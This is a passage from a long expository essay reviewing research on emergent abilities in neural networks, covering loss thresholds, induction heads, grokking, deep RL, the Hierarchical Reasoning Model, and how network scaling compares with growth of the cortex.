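They claim only that some reported emergent abilities are products of the analysis, not that language models have none. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the work had fully refuted emergence. One reply is that users often need the whole answer. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one faulty line may not run. The last column of the table is therefore the right one for judging when a machine becomes useful. But it doesn't show that the machine has begun to work differently, because a model that gets 90 percent of steps right may be doing what it did at 70 percent, only more reliably.

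Another reply, which Wei and colleagues had already made, is that an average of many steps can't explain a jump on a question with a single choice. But they had also measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. The remaining question is whether any jumps still appear with a smoother measure.

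### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, all with the same design and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested three of the models about every 43 billion tokens during training, which ran for up to 3 trillion tokens.

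Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were an exam in English, an exam in Chinese, a set of school mathematics problems, and a Chinese translation of those problems.

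Du and colleagues repeated the comparison on the two exams with continuous measures. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, did improve earlier (lower is better). Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement did not reflect learning. Suppose a model that knows nothing gives option A a probability of 70 percent on every question and the other three options 10 percent each. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it merely starts to treat the options equally, its score improves to 0.75, though it still doesn't know a single answer. The models scored better than 0.75 only beyond the threshold. Although a harsh measure can hide progress, a smooth one can also improve when there is none.

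This is fairly good evidence for a real threshold on the exams. The evidence is weaker for the mathematics problems, because Du and colleagues counted only exact answers as correct. Those problems take several steps, so this marking alone could produce the pattern.

Even on the exams, scores rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. The threshold is a level of loss, which a network can reach by being larger or, in these experiments, by training for longer. A model with 1.5 billion parameters and enough training text reached the same loss as a larger model trained on less, and then scored about as well. The value of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so we can't use it to predict when another model will pass the threshold.

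### Networks that differ only in their starting point

Most scaling studies train one network of each size. But training starts from random weights, and two networks of the same design may learn different things if their starting weights differ. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to see how much this matters.

One task was addition. They trained the networks on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, which requires a general method. They varied width and depth separately and trained 200 networks at each size. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one mostly right and the other mostly wrong. As size increased, the share of successful networks rose gradually.

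This can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose 30 percent of networks succeed at one size and 60 percent at the next. The typical network goes from failing to succeeding, although the chance of success only doubles. Someone who trains one network per size might see a jump at almost any point, or none. Zhao and colleagues found that, on the same task, some starting points gave a smooth curve and others gave an abrupt one.

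The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of exact answers, so the scoring method didn't create them. The networks also had to reach a minimum size. Those with one layer never handled the longer numbers, however wide they were, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. The successful group appeared abruptly at three layers when width was constant, or at two attention heads per layer when depth was constant, but most networks succeeded only at larger sizes. (An attention head is the part of a layer that fetches information from other positions in the text.) An ability can therefore become possible at a size well below the one where researchers first notice it.

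Width and depth did not always have the same effect. Within a certain range on a counting task, wider networks did worse on average while deeper ones did better.

Zhao and colleagues also tested grammar with networks that turned statements into questions. For example, "The bird that can sing will fly" becomes "Will the bird that can sing fly?" The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, "will". A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary, "can", and fails on this sentence. The training examples fitted both rules. Networks with three layers scored around 70 percent and followed neither rule consistently, while most networks with six layers scored 100 percent but some scored zero. Added depth made the networks consistent, but chance still influenced which rule they followed.

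Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a finished one, Qwen2.5, and gave its last attention layer and its output layer new random weights. They did this 80 times and trained each copy on news articles mixed with exam questions. When a tenth of the mixture was exam questions, the copies with 500 million parameters split into two groups. One scored close to zero because it hadn't learned to answer with a letter, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level of guessing. Nearly all the copies with 1.5 billion parameters scored at or above 25 percent. The effect therefore also occurs beyond toy networks, though learning to answer in the right format is a modest ability. Some of the rise in Du's exam results might also come from learning the format.

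### Abrupt changes during training

A network can also change abruptly during training while its size stays the same. In these cases, researchers have been able to find out what changed inside the network.

The best-known case is the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. It lets a transformer continue a pattern that has occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a story mentions "Dorothy Quill" and later repeats "Dorothy". The network predicts "Quill" in two stages:

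1. An attention head in one layer attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The first "Quill" now carries the record "comes after Dorothy".
2. At the second "Dorothy", a head in a later layer searches for a token with that record. It finds "Quill" and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next.

The second head is the induction head. It works for names the network has never seen because it uses the order of the tokens rather than their meaning.

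Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This difference reflects how well a network uses what it has already read. In networks with two or more layers, the difference grew abruptly early in training, as induction heads formed, and the overall loss curve had a small bump at the same point. After this transition, the difference was about the same in networks of very different sizes. Networks with one layer had no such transition.

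The two heads depend on each other, which probably explains why they form so quickly. The first head's records contribute little to copying until the second head reads them, and the second head has nothing to search for until those records exist. Once both work slightly, improving either one improves copying. In small networks, removing the induction heads also removed most of the advantage. In large models, the evidence that induction heads cause the advantage is mostly that the two appear at about the same time.

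Depth allows something new here, because a standard one-layer transformer cannot carry out the second stage on the results of the first. But two layers are enough, and one was enough when Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that each position automatically received information about the previous token.

Delayed generalisation, which researchers call grokking, can take much longer. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on arithmetic that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. In one experiment, they trained a network on half of all possible division problems for a clock with 97 hours. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 training steps, but it took about a million steps to get the other half right as well.

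Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a similar network did this. Their network learned addition on a clock with 113 hours. To add 100 and 30, it represented them as turns through 100/113 and 30/113 of a circle, at several different frequencies. Together, the turns make one full circle plus 17/113, and 17 is the right answer. By testing the parts that did this separately, Nanda and colleagues could see three overlapping stages:

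1. The network memorised the sums it was given.
2. The parts that compute with turns developed gradually, but memorised answers still spoiled the result on new sums.
3. The memorised answers faded, and accuracy on new sums rose quickly.

The fading came from a common setting called weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Memorising thousands of separate sums takes larger weights than applying one rule, so the shrinking eventually favours the rule.

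Accuracy rose suddenly near the end of a slow process, although the network had gained no new parts. A researcher who stopped training early would have concluded that this network was too small to learn the rule. Du and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen inside language models, because a model can fully learn some patterns, such as addition, while it still has much to learn about the rest of its training text.

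### A network with a thousand layers

The most vivid example of new behaviour in deeper networks comes from simulated bodies. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. Networks for such tasks usually have two to five layers, but they tried up to 1,024.

The system receives no examples to copy and no reward for reaching its goals. It acts in a simulated world and stores what happens. One part, the critic, learns to distinguish situations that followed a given action from situations taken from other attempts. It can then estimate which actions lead towards a goal. Another part, the actor, learns to choose the actions that the critic rates best for the goal it has been set.

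Wang and colleagues used ten tasks with a robot arm, a four-legged "ant" and a human-like body. Each attempt lasted 1,000 time steps, and the score was the number of steps spent near the goal. The table below lists six of the tasks.

| Task | Score with 4 layers | Score with 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 0.06 | 59 |
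| Ant, large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Robot arm, easy pushing task | 308 | 762 |

On several tasks, most of the gain came at one depth, such as eight layers for the ant in the large maze and 64 for the humanoid in the U-shaped maze. Movement also changed with depth. The humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal with four layers, but walked upright with 16. In the U-shaped maze, it still struggled at the wall and collapsed with 64 layers, but with 256 it learned to fold forward and launch itself over the wall, or to sit on the wall and work its way across. Scores in this maze rose further when Wang and colleagues deepened the critic to 1,024 layers, but they left the actor at 512 because training it at 1,024 was unstable.

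Within each task, the learning method and the simulated world were the same at every depth, but deeper networks had more parameters and took longer to train. In the U-shaped maze, training took about three hours with four layers and 134 hours with 1,024. The training data also differed, because each system learned from its own attempts, and one that could walk reached more of the maze than one that fell over.

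To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues let one system collect all the experience and trained a deep network and a shallow one on it. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one, so depth helped even with identical data. Both learners did badly when the collector was shallow, so greater capacity was of little use without good experience to learn from.

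Scores also improved when Wang and colleagues widened the four-layer networks from 256 units per layer to as many as 2,048, but adding depth helped more. A network with eight layers of 256 units beat the widest four-layer network on all three tasks they compared, with far fewer parameters. Wang and colleagues don't describe how the humanoid moved when controlled by the wide networks, so we can't tell whether extra width also changed its gait.

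The deep networks also seem to have represented the maze differently. In a maze where the ant had to start by moving away from its goal, a four-layer critic rated places by their straight-line distance from the goal, even through a wall. A 64-layer critic's ratings followed the corridors. In another test, the ant trained only on journeys of up to three units, then had to make longer ones. With four layers it completed only the easiest of these, which were four units long, but with 64 it sometimes completed the hardest, which were about six.

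The objection about marking applies to the scores, because a body that gets close to the goal but not close enough scores zero, but it doesn't explain a change from falling to walking. Chance might explain part of that change. Wang and colleagues report averages, which don't show whether the runs at each depth split into two groups, as Zhao's networks did.

Shallow networks may also be able to solve these tasks. SAC, an older learning method, used networks of ordinary size and did at least as well as the 64-layer system in both humanoid mazes. The four-layer networks' failure is therefore evidence about the learning method used to train them, not about what they could compute.

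The benefit of depth also depended heavily on the method. SAC and two similar methods gained nothing beyond four layers. When the system learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts instead of making its own, going from four to 64 layers made it much worse on two of three tasks. Even in the successful experiments, deep networks needed shortcuts between layers and other additions that stabilise training. Someone who only added layers to the usual design would probably have concluded that depth doesn't help.

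### A stricter definition

David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that most of the reported cases would not count as emergence in the study of complex systems, even if the jumps are real. On their definition, a system with an emergent property has a simpler, higher-level description that lets people predict its behaviour while ignoring most of the detail. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from its density, pressure and speed, without tracking individual molecules. A jump in a test score doesn't show that a network has such a description, so researchers have to find one inside the network.

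They also point out that language models differ from physical systems such as water, whose behaviour in bulk is surprising because its molecules and the forces between them are simple. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so a skill that seems new may have come largely from that text.

This definition is strict, but it picks out the better cases. Nanda's network meets it fairly well, since a few rotations of a circle describe what thousands of weights do. Induction heads arguably meet it too. The 64-layer critic might, if its ratings form a map of the maze, but Wang and colleagues offer only pictures of the ratings as evidence. The 2022 plots don't meet it, because they contain only scores.

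Many writers on language models still use the word in the looser sense. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from October 2026, defines emergent abilities by their sudden appearance above a certain size or amount of computation, but notes that researchers dispute whether they appear suddenly. The definitions can disagree because measured ability can jump without any new mechanism behind it, and a new mechanism can develop slowly for thousands of training steps before it shows in any test score.

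## What has been gained by enlarging systems modelled on the cortex?

Today's large language models resemble the cortex only loosely. Kurzweil wanted a machine built on the same plan as the cortex, and engineers have built several kinds of system that copy one of its features, such as its levels, columns or spikes. Some of these systems have grown thousands of times larger, so they offer a closer test of his claim than language models do.

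### Levels

Kunihiko Fukushima, a Japanese engineer, published the neocognitron in 1980. He drew on the discovery that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to an edge at one exact position, while others respond to the same edge anywhere in a small region. The neocognitron imitates these cells with two alternating kinds of layer. In the first kind, each unit responds to one small pattern in one patch of the image, and identical units cover the other patches. In the second kind, a unit fires if any of several neighbouring units in the previous layer has responded, so it still fires when the pattern shifts slightly. Further pairs of layers recognise larger shapes.

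In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network of this type, with about 10,000 parameters, to read handwritten digits from postcodes. They used backpropagation, the standard algorithm for calculating how much each weight contributed to an error. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built a version with 60 million parameters that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 15 percent of the test photographs, compared with 26 percent for the next best entry in the same competition.

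This is the clearest success for enlarging a hierarchy modelled on the cortex, but the larger network also had 1.2 million labelled photographs to learn from. Adding layers did not always help. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues found that a plain network with 34 layers fitted its training photographs worse than one with 18. They could improve the results by going to 152 layers only after they added shortcuts that let signals skip layers.

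### Columns

Hawkins's company Numenta turned his theory of stored sequences into software called hierarchical temporal memory. All the cells in a column respond to the same input, but each represents it in a different context. Suppose the software has learned the sequences ABCD and XBCY. When C follows A and B, one cell in the column for C fires and the software predicts D, but when C follows X and B, a different cell fires and it predicts Y. Adding the second cell gives the software a new ability, because with only one cell per column it could not distinguish the two contexts under any settings and would predict both letters.

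In 2016 Yuwei Cui, Subutai Ahmad and Hawkins used a hierarchical temporal memory network of 2,048 columns, each with 32 cells, to predict demand for taxis in New York. It did about as well as the best rival networks and adapted faster when the pattern of demand changed. Despite its name, this version had only one level, so the result doesn't show whether adding levels would help.

Hawkins's current project starts from a different idea, that each column can learn whole objects by itself. In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested this with Monty, software whose "learning modules" are modelled on columns. Monty moves a small sensor over a simulated object and stores what it senses at each point in a three-dimensional map. To recognise an object later, it keeps a list of hypotheses about which object it is touching, how the object is turned and where the sensor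 is. After each movement, it updates the evidence for each hypothesis. A curved surface could belong to a bowl or a mug, for instance, but a handle in the predicted place favours the mug.

Monty learned 77 household objects from 14 orientations each. With one module, it named 98.6 percent of them correctly in familiar orientations and 93.0 percent in new ones. It still named 73.1 percent when the researchers also added noise to the sensor readings and made every object the same blue.

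When Monty has several modules, they compare hypotheses by voting, which takes into account the distance between their sensors. Leadholm and colleagues found that adding modules greatly reduced the number of movements Monty needed, while accuracy stayed about level. Part of this gain may come from their rule that Monty stopped as soon as any two modules were confident. Even without voting, the fastest two of eight modules will usually finish sooner than both modules in a pair. Either way, adding modules made Monty faster at a task that one module could already do.

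These modules worked side by side, and Hawkins now thinks much of the cortex works this way too. In *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025, revised August 2026), Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay call the cortex a "heterarchy", a mixture of hierarchical and other connections. They point out that the second visual area, like the first, receives input from the eye through the thalamus. The primary areas for sight, hearing and touch also connect with one another in both directions, so none of them is above the others. As far as anyone knows, every column sends signals to parts of the brain that control movement.

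Levels still have a purpose in their theory, because connections between them let a column treat one whole object as part of another, such as a logo on a mug. An extra level would then not help much with recognising simple objects, but it could allow more deeply nested arrangements, which is close to what Kurzweil means by hierarchical thinking. The 2025 experiments did not test this. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) predicts that such systems will become more intelligent as their implementations become more sophisticated, a prediction about better designs as much as larger ones.

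### Local learning

Few neuroscientists think the cortex uses backpropagation in its standard form, because a synapse would need precise information about errors many layers away. Predictive coding avoids this. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed it as a model of visual cortex, and other researchers later turned it into a way of training networks. In one common version, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network's total error is

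F = ½ Σ (xₗ − Wₗ f(xₗ₋₁))²

Here xₗ is the activity of layer l, Wₗ contains the weights leading into that layer, and f is a fixed function such as the ReLU. During training, the first layer holds the input and the last holds the correct answer, while the activity in between changes until F stops falling. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity at one end of its connection and the error at the other, so the update needs no information from distant layers.

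The method worked in shallow networks but performed worse in deeper ones, partly because most of the error stayed near the output and the early layers learned little. *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) called scalability the field's most important open problem. In *μPC* (2025), Innocenti, Achour and Buckley trained networks of up to 128 layers by rescaling each layer's contribution according to the network's width and depth. The networks did well on simple classification tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, but a network with one hidden layer can do those too. Rescaling removes an obstacle to enlarging such networks, but these results do not yet show that enlarging them brings new abilities.

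### Spikes

Neurons in the cortex signal with brief pulses called spikes. In a simple model, a neuron's voltage rises with each input and leaks away between inputs. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. Neuromorphic computers use chips that work this way. They can save a lot of energy because units do little computation when they aren't firing.

In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, then the largest neuromorphic computer, with 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. Intel compared its number of neurons to that of a capuchin monkey's cortex. This doesn't give Hala Point a capuchin's abilities, such as cracking nuts with stones, and it does nothing until someone programs its connections. It also has only about 110 synapses per neuron, while a neuron in a primate's cortex has thousands. In August 2025 Zhejiang University announced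 Darwin Monkey, a machine with more than 2 billion neurons, and ran a version of the DeepSeek language model on it. The machine's ability to use language came from DeepSeek's training, so it is not evidence that 2 billion spiking neurons produce language.

The same is true of SpikingBrain, a family of spiking language models that a team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in 2025. The team made the 7-billion-parameter model by further training Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model. The result did roughly as well as comparable ordinary models and handled very long inputs much faster, so the gain was in efficiency.

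### Simulated anatomy

Some neuroscientists instead simulate the cortex in as much detail as they can to study how it works. Their largest simulations now match or approach real cortices in size, but much smaller ones do more.

| Simulation | Neurons | Source of the wiring | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain (2024) | over 125,000 | Microscope map of a real fly's brain | Predict which neurons respond to tastes and trigger feeding |
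| Spaun (2012) | 2.5 million | Calculated for chosen functions | Eight tasks, including copying digits and completing number patterns |
| Mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer (2025) | about 9 million | Statistics from mouse data | Reproduce patterns of electrical activity |
| Human-sized cortex on the JUPITER supercomputer (announced in 2025) | 20 billion | Statistics from anatomical data | Reproduce patterns of electrical activity |

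The difference lies in the wiring. For most of the mouse or human cortex, researchers know roughly which types of neuron connect and how often, but not the strength of each synapse, so they fill in the individual connections at random to match the known averages. The resulting simulation has realistic statistics but contains nothing that a particular animal learned, and little of the fine wiring that its development produced. It is a bit like a language model with random weights, which outputs gibberish at any size. The fly simulation instead uses a measured map of connections, and Spaun's designers worked out connections that would perform each task. Most simulations of cortex also have no body to move and no task to learn, so they could not acquire an animal's behaviour even with the right number of neurons.

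### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The most widely discussed of these systems is one of the smallest, with only 27 million parameters. Wang, Li and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, described it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (June 2025). It beat some much larger language models on puzzles. They based the design on the observation that higher areas of the cortex work on slower timescales than lower ones.

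The model (HRM) has two modules, both small transformers. The low-level module updates its state several times while the high-level state stays fixed, and then the high-level module updates once:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times
z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

Here x is the puzzle, z_L and z_H are the low-level and high-level states, and f_L and f_H are the two modules. A network that feeds its output back into itself often settles quickly into a state that further steps don't change. In HRM, each high-level update is supposed to give the low-level module a new problem.

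The two modules run inside an outer loop. In each round of this loop, the model runs two of these cycles and produces a complete answer, then starts the next round from the state it has reached. Training corrects the answer after every round, for up to 16 rounds. With four layers per module, three module updates per cycle, two cycles per round and 16 rounds, the puzzle passes through 384 layers in sequence.

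The researchers trained HRM on about 1,000 examples of each kind of puzzle. The hard Sudokus require a lot of trial and error, and the mazes require finding the shortest path through a 30-by-30 grid. In ARC-AGI, the solver sees two or three grids before and after a transformation, and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The table gives the percentage solved by HRM, by an ordinary transformer of the same size, and by a smaller successor called the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM).

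| System | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27 million | 0 | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |

Wang and colleagues claimed "nearly perfect" Sudoku performance from 1,000 examples, but their near-perfect results came from training on 3.8 million puzzles. In those experiments, making an ordinary transformer deeper improved its Sudoku score, while making it wider didn't. Even the deeper transformer stayed far behind their Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM).

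The jump from 0 to 55 percent on Sudoku looks like a new ability due to hierarchy. However, the ordinary transformer answered in one pass, so it lacked the outer loop as well as the two modules. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, tested the components separately. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* first confirmed that HRM worked, with scores of 32 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2 percent on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The foundation then changed one part at a time on the public puzzles:

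- Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, while keeping the outer loop, cost only about 5 percentage points. Even this gap may partly reflect the extra computation that HRM uses.
- Allowing a second round added 13 points, and allowing eight rounds doubled the score for one.
- Training with 16 rounds instead of one raised the score by more than 15 points even when the model had only one round at test time.

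The outer loop therefore mattered far more than the hierarchy, and it helped mainly during training. ARC Prize also found that HRM receives each new grid with an identifying number for the puzzle, but without the puzzle's worked examples. It has to learn during training which rule goes with each number, so it can't attempt an unfamiliar puzzle without more training. HRM still scored 31 percent when ARC Prize trained it only on the worked examples from the test puzzles, compared with 41 percent with the full training set.

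### Dropping the hierarchy

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) went further and removed the hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses a single two-layer network to revise a draft answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes six times and the draft once, then repeats. She argues that HRM's high-level state was just the current draft, not a more abstract plan.

She also measured the effect of each choice on Sudoku, using a version of TRM without attention that scored 87.4 percent. (That version solved none of the mazes, so no single design was best at everything.)

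| Change to TRM | Sudoku score |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for the notes and the draft | 82.4 |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions | 79.5 |
| Notes split into seven states instead of two in all | 77.6 |
| One state for both the notes and the draft | 71.9 |
| Training corrects only the last steps of each round, as in HRM | 56.5 |

A system with more parameters did worse here, even with about the same number of sequential steps. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that a larger network learns too many peculiarities of the 1,000 training puzzles, but she has no theory to confirm it. The result might be different with millions of puzzles. Repeating the same layers more often helped up to a point. The score rose from 63.2 percent with 7 layers passed through per round to 81.9 percent with 20 and 87.4 percent with 42, then fell to 84.2 percent with 72. The last row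 of the table suggests that HRM lost more from its training shortcut than it gained from its two levels.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) later reached a similar conclusion about the hierarchy. A looping transformer with only one state solved slightly more Sudokus than HRM. The roles of HRM's high-level "slow planner" and low-level "fast worker" also varied with the task. On Sudoku, freezing the low-level state after the first step made almost no difference, but freezing the high-level state reduced accuracy by 9 points. In mazes, the developing path was mainly in the low-level state, and replacing that state midway through with one from another maze reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 points.

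This also weakens a comparison that Wang and colleagues made with the brain. They measured how many independent directions a module's activity varies in, using a number called the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the amount of variation in one direction, so activity that varies equally in ten directions has a PR of 10. After training on Sudoku, the high-level module had a PR of 90 and the low-level module 30, a ratio of 3.0, compared with about 2.25 between higher and lower cortical areas in the mouse. An untrained HRM had a PR of about 41 in both modules, so training produced the difference. But if the high-level state simply holds the draft answer, it should vary a lot from one Sudoku to another, whether or not the model works like cortex. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

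It is also unclear how much these models solve puzzles by working through them step by step. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that HRM can fail a puzzle with only one blank cell. On harder puzzles, its answer often becomes correct suddenly, at one step, and it sometimes gets stuck on a wrong answer. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM gets most of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles from its first recursion step, so a long chain of steps explains little of its success there. Voting among its answers to 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle added almost 11 points to its accuracy.

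Ordinary language models have since overtaken both systems. In 2025 HRM scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, while OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5 percent. ARC Prize's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 gives that model 97.5 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has reached 98 percent at $0.52 per puzzle. ARC Prize's run of HRM cost $1.48 per puzzle, but that included training the model, which Gemini's figure does not. Small looping networks remain interesting because they do so much with so few parameters, and in 2025 ARC Prize gave the TRM paper its first prize for research.

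In May 2026, Sapient Intelligence (2026) launched HRM-Text, a language model built on an enlarged version of its design. According to the company, HRM-Text has a billion parameters, about 37 times as many as the original HRM, and needed only a thousandth of the training text that leading models use. Comparing the two HRMs can't show what the extra size contributed, because the original solved puzzles and was trained on different data. That would require a series of HRMs of different sizes with the same training.

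### Do ordinary networks become more like the cortex as they grow?

A network might come to resemble the cortex without anyone designing it to, if large networks and brains arrive at similar solutions. Researchers test this by showing the same images to a network and to monkeys. They fit a formula that predicts the activity of recorded neurons from the activity of the network's units, then check its predictions on new images. To compare behaviour, they check whether the network gets the same images wrong as people or monkeys do.

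In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained vision networks of many sizes on different amounts of data. The match with behaviour kept improving as the networks and training sets grew. The match with neurons improved at first, especially for higher visual areas, then levelled off in every condition they tested. Some designs, including convolutional ones, matched the neurons fairly well before much training, so part of the resemblance comes from the design rather than size or training.

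Larger networks may therefore make increasingly human-like choices while their internal workings stop getting closer to the brain's. Or the test may be too crude to detect further improvement, since it relies on a limited set of recordings and a simple formula.

Studies of language at first suggested the opposite. In 2023 Richard Antonello, Aditya Vaidya and Alexander Huth used language models to predict brain scans of people listening to stories, and the predictions improved steadily as the models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. But larger models also have more units in each layer, so the formula that predicts the scans has more inputs. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues compared eight sizes of one model family at many points in training and controlled for the number of units. Size then no longer reliably predicted how well a model matched the brain. The match improved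 early in training, along with the models' command of grammar, and levelled off while their knowledge and reasoning were still improving.

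## How far does the comparison between cortical growth and network scaling hold?

Large networks may stop becoming more like the cortex internally, but the two could still respond to enlargement in the same way. If they do, experiments on networks are evidence about the effects of enlarging the cortex. The table compares the growth of the cortex with the enlargement of a language model.

| | Cortex, from mouse to human | Language model |
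|---|---|---|
| What increases | Neurons, from about 14 million to 16 billion, and their synapses | Parameters, from millions to hundreds of billions |
| What stays the same | Six layers, the main types of neuron, links with the thalamus | The type of layer and the training algorithm |
| Experience | In a human, under 100 million words by age 13, plus sight, touch and movement | 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla |
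| What shapes the result | Natural selection shapes the genes, and learning adjusts the synapses | Engineers choose the design, and training adjusts the parameters |
| Time to learn | About six weeks to maturity in a mouse, 15 years or more in a human | Weeks or months |
| Energy | About 3 megawatt-hours for a human brain over 15 years | About 1,300 megawatt-hours for GPT-3 |

Chinchilla had over 10,000 times as many words to learn from as a 13-year-old, and it also had more data relative to its size. A human brain has a commonly estimated 100 trillion synapses, or about 200,000 for every second of a 15-year childhood. Chinchilla had 20 tokens for every parameter. A second of sight carries far more information than a token, but researchers measured the scaling laws mostly on networks with more tokens than parameters, so applying those laws to a brain means going far outside the measured range.

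The energy figure for the brain assumes about 25 watts, which follows from 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons. The figure for GPT-3 is a 2021 estimate by David Patterson and colleagues. The brain needs only about a 400th as much energy, but it has a head start. GPT-3 began with random parameters, while a newborn's brain develops under genes that natural selection has shaped for hundreds of millions of years.

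### Synapses and parameters

Counting each synapse as one parameter is a poor way to compare the abilities of a brain and a network, because the result depends on how large networks happen to be at the time. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence*, Sejnowski (2020) estimated that a cubic millimetre of cortex contains a billion synapses, about the number of weights in the largest networks he knew of. He concluded that the cortex had the power of hundreds of thousands of such networks. A few months later OpenAI announced GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. By the same method, the cortex had the power of only about 2,000 networks of that size, though the cortex itself had not changed.

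Unlike a parameter, which is a fixed number after training, a synapse can strengthen or weaken within seconds of use. Sejnowski notes that chemical reactions inside the synapse depend on its activity over the past seconds to hours.

A synapse's effect also depends on its neighbours. In *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning*, the mathematician David Mumford (2020) explains that a human pyramidal cell, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, can have up to 30,000 synapses. Some of these synapses have NMDA receptors, which detect when a new signal reaches a stretch of dendrite that is already active. The receptors can keep that stretch active for a tenth of a second or more. One hypothesis is that each branch of the dendrites does its own calculation and the cell combines the results.

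In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how complex a single neuron is by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one pyramidal cell from a rat. The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately, so by this measure one neuron is about as complex as a small deep network. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

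One parameter in an artificial network can correspond to many synapses in the cortex. A convolutional network applies the same weights to every patch of an image, and a transformer applies the same weights to every token. The cortex has no known way to share a synapse between distant places, so it needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field.

Synapses and network parameters are closer in precision. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, notes that synapses seem to have a limited number of possible strengths and cites work that puts the number at about ten. Some computer chips now store each parameter as one of 16 values. This suggests that a synapse and a parameter could hold similar amounts of information, but not that they contribute equally to a computation.

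### Two designs that tolerate enlargement

Mumford supports the comparison without equating cortical and artificial units. He observes that companies and other organisations usually need radical changes when they grow by a large factor. The cortex grew by a factor of more than 1,000 between mouse and human, yet he thinks it hardly changed in other ways. He infers that whatever algorithm makes mice clever also works for people.

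Artificial networks also keep working when they are enlarged. In lectures, Mumford trains a network with 12 weights to tell points inside a circle from points outside it. GPT-3 has about 15 billion times as many weights, and engineers trained it by the same basic method of small corrections. Mumford finds it astonishing that the method still works at that size.

Sejnowski similarly argues that the cortex's great expansion relative to the core of the brain suggests that its design is scalable and that "more is better". He adds that nobody in the 1980s knew how well neural networks would scale. Many other AI methods need explosively more computation as a problem grows, but the computation needed to train a network rose only in proportion to its number of parameters, and performance kept improving.

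Cortical growth does resemble network scaling, but Mumford understates how much the cortex changed. Neurons are packed much less densely in a human cortex than in a mouse's, and human neurons have more elaborate dendrites than even a chimpanzee's. Networks also needed changes, such as the shortcut connections between layers that made very deep ones trainable. The cerebellum grew too, gaining neurons roughly in proportion to the cortex across mammals.

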